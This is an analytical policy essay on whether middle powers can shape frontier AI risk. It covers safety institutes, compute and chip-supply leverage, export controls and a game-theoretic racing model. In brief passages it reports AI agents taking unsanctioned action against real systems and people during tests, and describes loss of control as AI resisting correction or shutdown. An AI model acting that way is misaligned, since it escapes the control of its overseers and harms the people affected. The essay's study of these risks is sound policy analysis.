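# Can middle powers shape frontier AI risk, or do the United States and China decide?

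## The two claims, and what would count as influence

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and those models affect people everywhere. Since 2023, other governments have set up testing bodies, passed laws and held summits to try to make the technology safer. Meanwhile, the United States and China have begun to talk to each other directly. Officials and researchers disagree about how much other governments' efforts matter compared with what Washington and Beijing decide.

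### Frontier models and their risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. "General-purpose" describes the range of tasks a model can do and "frontier" describes how capable it is compared with its contemporaries, so a general-purpose model can be well behind the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) maintains this distinction. Capability is hard to define in law, so legislators often use the amount of training computation as a proxy. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth of the Californian figure. Both thresholds are fixed, so a model can remain above them long after better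 models have overtaken it.

The severe risks at issue are misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that people use a model to help them attack others, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it and resists correction or shutdown. In July 2026 the UK's testing institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. These events fell far short of catastrophe, but they show that the behaviour occurs outside thought experiments.

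Concentration of power is a different sort of danger because it can arise even when the technology works exactly as its owners want. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a funder's call for research proposals that closed in October 2026, warns that a company, state or small group that controls very advanced systems could gain economic, political and military power that nobody else could check.

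Training determines much of what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those capabilities. A government such as Canada's or Kenya's can regulate a bank or hospital that uses the model, but by then the model already has them. Schwab and colleagues write that such a government "cannot license or tax" the company that developed the model.

### Which states are middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what makes a middle power, and writers on AI have added more definitions. Schwab and colleagues define one as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy their models, through its market, regional influence or regulatory activity. A jurisdiction counts as a host if a developer headquartered there has trained a model past the 10^26 threshold. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train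 general-purpose models, but outside estimates of their computing use put them below the threshold, so France and Canada are among the study's twenty middle powers. The UK is also on the list, though its place depends on how one assigns nationality to a company, since Google DeepMind, a leading frontier developer, has its headquarters in London and its parent company in California.

Others define middle powers by wealth or by listing them. In AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), the policy researcher Anton Leicht describes them as advanced economies with some niche or source of leverage, and suggests the G20 without China and the United States as a shorthand. Astralis Foundation names ten countries, including the UK and France, along with blocs like the EU. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026)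 uses the term for nearly every country that is not a great power. UK Technology Secretary Liz Kendall has also used the term, speaking of working with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

The choice of definition changes the answer. The G20 shorthand leaves out the Netherlands, Singapore and Taiwan, which together have much of the world's chip-making expertise but are not members in their own right. A test based on economic advancement leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, where legislators are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample of twenty. The DeepMind question matters to the case for influence through testing because much of that case rests on Britain. If British officials get access to frontier models partly because London has a large laboratory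 and people who have worked in it, their success may be hard to repeat in Norway or Chile.

A middle power here means a state or bloc outside the United States and China with enough wealth, market size, expertise or supply-chain position to bargain over AI. The definition rests on bargaining position because that is the most useful test for a question about influence. It includes the UK, the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but leaves open how far a London laboratory with an American owner is a British asset.

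### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The UK founded the first in 2023, the year of its summit at Bletchley Park, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the federal standards agency NIST. In 2024 NIST announced the institute's first agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its agreements and assessments. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By then the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its word for AI, a term some experts call more aspirational than accurate (Terrill 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means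 for the Pentagon*).

Typically, the developer first grants the institute pre-deployment access, which is permission to examine a model before the public can use it. The institute's staff then run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. They report their findings to the developer, which decides whether to fix any faults, delay the release or go ahead as planned.

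Institutes usually have no power to compel that last decision, or even to insist on access. NIST describes the companies that work with CAISI as doing so "on a voluntary basis", and the agreements it announced in May 2026, which extended testing before release to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, are part of the same arrangement. The American government's own tests of hacking ability are also voluntary. The White House settled their details in August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The pattern is similar outside the United States. Schwab and colleagues found that almost no evaluation body in their twenty jurisdictions had the power to act on its findings.

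An institute does have information that the developer may want. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports CAISI's own claim that its collaborations were "driving voluntary product improvements". Institutes also differ in purpose. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks, but also guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An American official can therefore work with British testers while opposing European regulators.

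### The two claims

The great-power claim holds that competition between the United States and China sets the trajectory of frontier AI. Nearly all the developers are subject to the laws of those two countries. Each government can point to the other as a reason to keep going, so any safety measure that slows development appears to help the rival. Other countries depend on the two for computing power, model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and access to finished systems, so they have little leverage. Leicht calls it conventional wisdom in AI policy that, for advanced systems, the policies of the United States, and perhaps China, matter most. He partly agrees, but argues that other economies matter greatly to how the technology affects people's lives.

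Reporting from 2026 gives the great-power claim some support. Experts in The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) expect countries without powerful models of their own to have limited influence and to face growing pressure to choose between an American-led grouping and a Chinese one. Several countries still refuse to choose, and Kazakhstan joined both groupings within about three weeks. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes alignment with a framework convened in Washington as the default for middle powers that have not built their own. The great-power claim can be true even if smaller states are active, because the claim is that they act within limits that the American and Chinese governments set and can change.

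The evaluation claim is that smaller states add value mainly through their expertise in testing. Its premise is that few people outside the companies can judge whether a frontier model would help a novice make a pathogen, or whether it would behave differently if it could detect that it was being tested. The companies have a commercial interest in the answers, and the two great powers have little reason to trust each other's results. A country with skilled testers can therefore provide testing that developers and both governments need, even if it has no model or chip factory of its own.

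This is more plausible than it may sound, partly because the American institute has little money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Demand for testing skill also seems real. Kendall told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, although a minister has an interest in saying so. Before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would work out how to share ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That could open a role for a trusted outside tester, but it could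 equally mean that the two countries intend to manage without one.

The evaluation claim depends heavily on the word "mainly", and it could be wrong even if middle powers matter a great deal, because another source of influence might matter more. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would put market access first. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, to admit only companies that accept mandatory testing and independent audits. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, see the best opening in adapting frontier AI to a country's own government and economy. Control over a scarce part of the chip supply is another candidate. It is also possible that evaluation is what middle powers do best but that it changes very little.

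Companies complicate both claims. Schwab and colleagues observe that a small number of developers make the most consequential decisions about these models, and the US government has largely let them. The safety accord that technology executives reached with the White House in September 2026 rests on voluntary standards. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that, around the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace their work on new models and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him, while President Trump dismissed the concerns. So "the United States decides" can mean that the government decides, or that a company decides and the government allows it. A middle power may find it much easier to persuade a company to fix a fault than to persuade Washington to change its policy, but a company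 that grants access as a favour can also withdraw it.

### Four outcomes a state might affect

Both claims can be true because they may concern different things. One is the speed of frontier development, which depends on chips, electricity, money and researchers, and on how developers choose to use them. A smaller state could slow development if it controls a choke point, meaning a supply that AI development needs and few firms or states can provide, and if it is willing to accept the consequences of using it.

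Safeguards at release are a separate outcome. They include the refusals, access limits and security measures that a developer has in place when the public gets the model. Testers have their most direct influence here, since they may find a weakness while there is still time to fix it. A market-access condition affects the same outcome by requiring the safeguards before the model can be sold.

Middle powers might also influence what the great powers agree with each other. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the two presidents agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Bessent added that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. In September, the two sides had discussed a separate mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but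 VOA noted that it was not yet working in mid-November. A middle power might host such talks, draft their terms or help verify that the parties are doing what they promised.

The last of these is the resilience of other societies, meaning how well they withstand harm once a dangerous model exists. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government announced steps to improve its cyber defences and said it would consider a law requiring serious AI incidents to be reported. A state can do much of this without anyone else's consent. Such measures reduce the damage at home but don't change the model itself, so a country could become very resilient even if the great-power claim were entirely correct about speed.

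### Counterfactual influence

A state has counterfactual influence on a decision if the decision would have gone differently without what the state did. This is a stricter test than taking part. By October 2026, a group of 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, had issued a joint statement asking for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House described it as "just a call to action", though perhaps a promising sign of coordination. The signatories all took part, but they had no influence if every developer and both great powers then did what they had already planned to do. A country would have influence, even without signing a declaration, if testers at its institute found a way past a model's safeguards that nobody else had noticed and the developer held the release back for two weeks to close the gap.

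Nobody can observe what would have happened if the state had done nothing, so the evidence is always indirect. The best evidence is a plan recorded before the intervention, a different decision after it, and a reason given by the person who decided. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a developer may change course over a lawsuit, a competitor's launch or a fault that its own staff found. Influence also depends on whether someone else would have done the same work. If the company's engineers would have found the same weakness three days later, the institute only brought the discovery forward by three days.

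The test can also miss real influence. A developer that expects a thorough examination may strengthen its safeguards before the testers arrive, so that they find little to report. Influence also need not make anything safer. A clean result from a respected institute could give a company the confidence to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

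## Where the computing power, models, money and chip supply lie

The claim that the United States and China decide frontier AI risk rests largely on counts of chips, models and money. All of these counts put the United States well ahead and China second, but they differ on how large a share other countries hold. Much of the difference comes from what is counted, since a computer can be located in one country, owned by a company in another and used by a third.

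### Computing power

Training a frontier model takes computing power, or "compute", from a very large number of specialised chips working together. The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, an essay the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) published before India's AI summit in February 2026. The essay gives no method, but the figure matches *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers and found 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, gives the same shares for May 2025 and adds that Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a digest of Epoch data by the bank MUFG, puts the EU's share below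 5%.

A dataset of this kind misses machines that nobody has announced or verified. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds for that reason. In October 2026 Epoch instead traced chips through customs records and production data. It found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, as summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, nearly twice what the supercomputer data suggest. But the American share of new compute has risen, from 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the Epoch data.

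Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad may explain part of the gap. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies had the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a standard unit of compute. That total includes chips in foreign data centres, and ChinaTalk was confident only in its order of magnitude. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, which would give China about 16%. ChinaTalk believed at the time that Chinese companies rented more than a third of their compute abroad. Without the rented chips, the share falls below 11%, close to the customs figure. The two methods may therefore give similar figures for compute inside China and differ mainly in whether they count what Chinese companies can use abroad.

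Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their machines are in other countries and count toward those countries' totals, though the host governments have little say over them. For example, the Emirati company G42 will build the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies.

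The United States can also use export law to control who uses AI chips in other countries. A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more compute than a small cluster of roughly 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. If the Commerce Department enforces the rule, American officials will decide who can rent advanced AI chips in countries such as Malaysia.

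These totals overstate how much computing power a newcomer would need. It would have to match one leading laboratory, which is a much smaller task than matching the United States. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers.

### Models and money

ECFR counted 73 cutting-edge models from the United States and China in 2024 and 13 from the rest of the world. Epoch's list of notable models included 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models for 2025, according to figures from South Korea's science ministry cited by Brookings. Four more South Korean models joined the list in the first half of 2026.

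Eight models is a lot for a country with South Korea's resources, but counting models understates concentration at the top because it gives the world's best model the same weight as one far behind it. Brookings judges that the South Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese systems. Leicht, the policy researcher who partly accepts the great-power claim, thinks that Mistral, Cohere and similar companies have not come close to the frontier.

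The gap in spending is wider still. Brookings expects capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. South Korea's national budget for the same year set aside 10.1 trillion won for AI, or about $7 billion, roughly one-hundredth as much. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, the first of which should open around mid-2028. Public funds will provide up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion from investors. The combined €30 billion would be about 5% of what the five American companies may spend in 2026.

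However, spending is an imperfect guide to capability. The American companies are buying computers to serve billions of customers as well as to train models. According to Stanford, private AI investment in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. By private investment alone, China would look like a minor player, though it is clearly second in AI. The Chinese figure leaves out much of the money that the state directs.

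Almost any country can afford to train a modest national model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that training one would cost Brazil or Mexico $8–14 million on H100 chips, or $19–32 million on the older A100. It calls such models "usable", meaning good enough for many public services and open to local auditing, but well below the frontier. A government that owns one can rely less on foreign suppliers for routine work, but gains no influence over the models that carry the most severe risks.

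### What catching up would cost

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what it would cost middle powers to build a frontier model. Leicht wrote it in June 2026, just after an American export order had led Anthropic to withdraw its best models worldwide. He has long doubted that middle powers should try to build one, and says readers can take the essay as either a plan or proof that the plan is hopeless.

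Leicht's estimate starts from the computing capacity that one major American laboratory has scheduled. A middle-power project would serve fewer customers at first, so it would need less compute for running models, but perhaps more for research. He concludes that the project would need about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and five to six gigawatts of power over four years. Buying the chips and housing them in reasonably secure data centres would cost $275–300 billion, including a premium for the project's inexperience. Another $25 billion would buy out roughly half of the existing AI companies in these countries. His total is $500 billion, which leaves around $175–200 billion for everything else. He warns that he is no expert on chips and that readers should trust only the order of magnitude.

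Three million chips is fifteen times the number in xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025. ECFR expects each European gigafactory to hold up to 100,000 chips, so all seven together would provide less than a quarter of the three million Leicht has in mind. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, aims to build models for robots and industry. It plans a cluster of about 27,500 newer chips, less than 1% of three million.

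Money looks like a smaller obstacle than chips. Leicht's total is $125 billion a year. Brookings reports that public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, or 13.6% of the EU's output. On those figures, the project would cost about 0.7% of that output a year even if the EU paid for all of it. That is a lot for one laboratory, but European governments have borrowed on that scale when they thought the need was urgent.

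Time is a harder problem. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites evidence that the most advanced models become two to three and a half times as expensive each year. If that continues, a coalition that needs two years to build its first large cluster will face a frontier four to twelve times as expensive as when it started. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that the speed of connecting a data centre to power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. It estimates that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site over $500 million across its life. Scaled proportionally to Leicht's five or six gigawatts, that is $25–30 billion for each lost year. Leicht expects delay to cost much more, and told the interviewer Tom Reed that the price of the whole project would rise by about $100 billion every six months. An earlier Centre for Future Generations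 plan for a European laboratory devoted to trustworthy AI asked for only €35 billion over three years.

The greatest obstacle may be that the coalition wants to escape dependence on the United States but would have to buy its chips from Nvidia, an American company, under US export law. Brookings notes that Noetra's chips also expose it to US jurisdiction. If the US government disliked the project, it could attach conditions to chip licences or use its security alliances to discourage members. Leicht expects it to approach them one at a time, for instance by offering Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia might commit, but doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea reliably would. Without those three, the coalition would lack some of the best AI researchers and most of the advanced memory chips in the world.

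### Building together, specialising or aligning

ECFR proposes that the EU start a "club" of middle powers to share research and computing centres. Members would pay for access to the European gigafactories and open their own facilities in return. ECFR accepts that catching up by the usual method is probably too expensive for any single member, so the club would also pursue new approaches, such as AI that learns from the physical world. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) proposes a similar "Airbus for AI", named after the European aircraft-maker, that would train open models for many countries to build on.

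Leicht replies to the bet on new methods that a breakthrough might happen, but a developer with far more compute would probably find it first. *Capability club* has another weakness if the aim is to reduce risk. ECFR recommends leaving regulation until later because most middle powers are more interested in innovation. The club could put whatever safeguards it liked on its own model, but American and Chinese developers would be as free as before and would have one more competitor.

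*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes a US-led partnership in which allies pool money for the computing cluster. A cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the training run it hosts. This arrangement avoids American opposition. It might also give the allies influence within a frontier developer, but how much would depend on terms that the United States would be in a strong position to set.

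Other proposals don't require middle powers to compete at the frontier. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a great power, share resources with other countries, or hedge by using several suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has aligned, trading capital and energy for privileged access to American technology. Japan hedges by using American chips and cloud services alongside Japanese-language models for its government. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that South Korea, Singapore and India can turn hedging into influence, because rivals who can't verify each other's AI systems may accept certification by a capable third country. That influence would depend partly on the country's technical reputation, which makes the argument similar to the evaluation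 claim.

Brookings wants middle powers to specialise together in AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where American platforms are less entrenched and buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Governments would commit part of their normal purchasing to the joint products. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a balance sheet and firm orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies. Even this less ambitious plan would need several hundred billion dollars, far more than existing European and national funds can provide.

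For a government that wants prosperity or secure public services, specialising looks like much better value than building a frontier model. But it does little about frontier risk unless the speciality is something frontier developers need. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* favours this kind of speciality, advising countries to own bottlenecks and trade them for access to models and protection. A country that uses its leverage to get the newest model, though, has less left to press for safer ones.

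### What open weights change

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months, slightly more than in October 2025. Chinese companies now lead in publishing open-weight models. On this measure, a government that loses access to American models could soon have an open-weight model that is nearly as good, at little cost.

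A general average can hide larger gaps on particular tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. On 41 tasks that involved attacking known flaws in widely used browser software, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code, while the best closed models reached it on about twenty. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got weaker results from them.

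Open weights give a middle power real security of supply, because no foreign official can switch off a model that is already on the country's own computers. But the country needs enough computers to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about eighteen H100s before the model runs, and a national service would need many copies. The Chinese developer, or its government, could also decide not to publish the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are a more capable but also more politically exposed fallback than people assume.

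Open weights also make safeguards harder to enforce. Anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals out of the model, and no regulator can recall every copy. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the test. Open weights therefore weaken the American government's power to deny a capability to others and every government's power to impose conditions on its use. Delaying the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

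### The supplies that smaller states hold

The chip supply chain, by contrast, depends heavily on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. According to Chatham House, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print the finest circuits. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Japanese companies make much of the world's silicon wafers, chip-making equipment and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits.

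AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. According to closelooknet (2026), an unsigned and therefore weak source, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung hold about 88% of that market. Epoch provides better evidence of how much the memory matters. It estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could be around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

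Neither the United States nor China can currently make the best AI chips alone. Both depend on a few suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so these four countries look much stronger in chip supply than in any count of models. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks, so a restriction by these suppliers would probably hurt China more.

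### What happened when states used them

The clearest case began in 2019, when the Dutch government, after American lobbying, did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. ASML has never sold one there. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and to American chip-making tools. Chinese factories could easily have got round those rules by buying Dutch and Japanese tools, so Washington pressed both governments to adopt similar controls. They agreed early in 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's less advanced machines in September.

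American officials wanted these restrictions because they were worried about Chinese military power and expected AI to improve weapons and military decisions. The Dutch government said it wanted to keep its goods out of foreign weapons, avoid strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. None of the three governments made the restrictions depend on how safely anyone developed AI. Some supporters of the controls hope that a longer American lead would give American companies time to be careful, but the rules don't require companies to use the time that way.

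The restrictions have greatly slowed Chinese chip-making. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, a trading commentary by Heffernan, relays an estimate that only 26% of the chips from the leading process at SMIC, China's main foundry, work properly, against 90% at TSMC. Chinese companies bought as many machines as they could while the Dutch rules were being negotiated and phased in, and China accounted for 46% of ASML's system sales in the third quarter of 2023. If the Dutch had acted in October 2022, Chinese factories would probably have less equipment today. A middle power therefore affected the speed of AI development in China, but it did so by narrowing and delaying a policy that another government had designed.

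The 2025 Nexperia dispute is better evidence about retaliation than about AI. Nexperia is a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, Wingtech, and it makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to gain the power to block the company's major decisions. He said he feared Europe would lose technology and production capacity. The United States had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist and had just extended such restrictions to subsidiaries. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to go if the company wanted an exemption. The Dutch government denied that it had acted under American pressure.

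Within days, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries warned of shortages, and Honda cut production. China relaxed the ban after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. The Netherlands had legal authority over the company's headquarters, but China controlled a later production step that was just as hard to replace. The settlement also depended partly on a meeting the Dutch did not attend. AI safety played no part in the dispute.

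The United States launched the Pax Silica framework in December 2025 to secure such supplies in advance, chiefly against Chinese pressure. It covers critical minerals, chips, computing infrastructure and models. Brookings counted 24 signatories in September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined only in late June because France had at first opposed it. Members benefit from joining, since no country wants to face a Chinese export ban alone. But the framework was Washington's idea, and its aims concern supply and competition rather than the safety of the models.

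Membership in Pax Silica may also limit what the suppliers can do together. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 countries that had signed a related American statement on AI. The draft describes Pax Silica as a commitment that members cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". This wording was probably aimed at China's rival organisation, but Brookings points out that it could also cover an independent project among middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

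### From holding a supply to using it

In each of these cases, the state with the supply faced limits that market share doesn't show. First, the supply usually belongs to a company. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and every restriction loses it customers and gives Chinese engineers a stronger reason to build a substitute. When Japan restricted exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, South Korean companies found other suppliers and began to make some of the materials themselves. A state therefore has the most leverage when it has threatened to cut off supply but has not yet done so.

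American law is another limit. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources made by a subsidiary in California, and US rules cover some foreign equipment built with American technology, so Washington has a way to restrict Dutch exports even if the Dutch object. The Netherlands has no comparable power over American chips. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence, so it is hard to imagine any of them withholding chips or memory from American companies over a dispute about safeguards. Brookings advises against even presenting such supplies as leverage, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

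Restricting lithography exports is also an imprecise way to make AI safer. If ASML stopped shipping, the machines already in Taiwan would keep working, and developers would keep using the chips they have. The effect on new models might take years to appear, and it would affect developers regardless of how careful they are, along with other chip users such as hospitals and carmakers. A supplier that wanted better safeguards would have to make continued deliveries conditional on them, specify what developers must do, and be able to check that they had done it. No government has tried this with chips or chip-making equipment, so there is no direct evidence of whether it would work.

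## What models of racing and bargaining predict

The EU's AI Act already attaches safety duties to the most capable AI models sold in Europe. There is much less evidence of how developers and the great powers would respond to stricter demands, or to a supplier that made chip sales conditional on safety. People who disagree about the likely result therefore argue largely from models of racing and bargaining. Some of these are mathematical and others are strategies described in prose, but all start with assumptions about what each player wants and knows, and then work out what the players would do. Such a model can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but not that real governments will act as it predicts.

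### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

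A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival wins and succeeds, and 0 if the winner, whoever it is, causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, which determines how much a team can gain by being careless. Giving up all precautions adds at most 1 to its score, which is a lot if µ is 0.5 but very little if µ is 10.

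Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they dislike each other more or when more of them compete.

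If every team knows the others' capabilities, the result depends on the capability gap between the best two. The runner-up could overtake the leader by dropping enough precautions, but its AI would then be more likely to cause a disaster. The leader can therefore take some precautions before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the runner-up. That limit is the gap divided by e, the level of enmity between the teams. With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, leaving a 70% chance of disaster.

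In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and the more capable teams take more care. With µ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

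Nobody knows µ or e for real developers, so only the direction of these changes is useful. One of them applies to a middle-power laboratory, which would add a team to the race. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, complains that safety advocates have been slow to support such projects for fear of creating another racer, and calls this a bad reason. In this model it is a fairly good reason, provided the newcomer gets close to the lead. A laboratory that everyone knows to be far behind would not change the gap between the top two teams. The reason also fails when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

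### What evaluations would tell the racers

In the table, the risk rises as teams learn more, because a leader that knows a rival is close will give up precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But when µ and enmity are both low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% in the first case and 78% in the second.

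This looks like a serious problem for the evaluation claim, since an institute that publishes a comparison of frontier models tells each developer how close its rivals are. The effect on a race depends on the result. The model would predict more caution from American developers if the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 convinced them that they had a comfortable lead in cyberattack capabilities, and less caution if it showed the two sides were level.

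However, "capability" in the model means a team's ability to build AI quickly, whereas much of an institute's work is testing whether an AI system would help someone make a weapon, or whether its safeguards hold under attack. In the model, each team knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster, so testers would have nothing to discover. Real developers don't know this, and if they tend to underestimate the danger, a good evaluation could make them more careful even in a close race.

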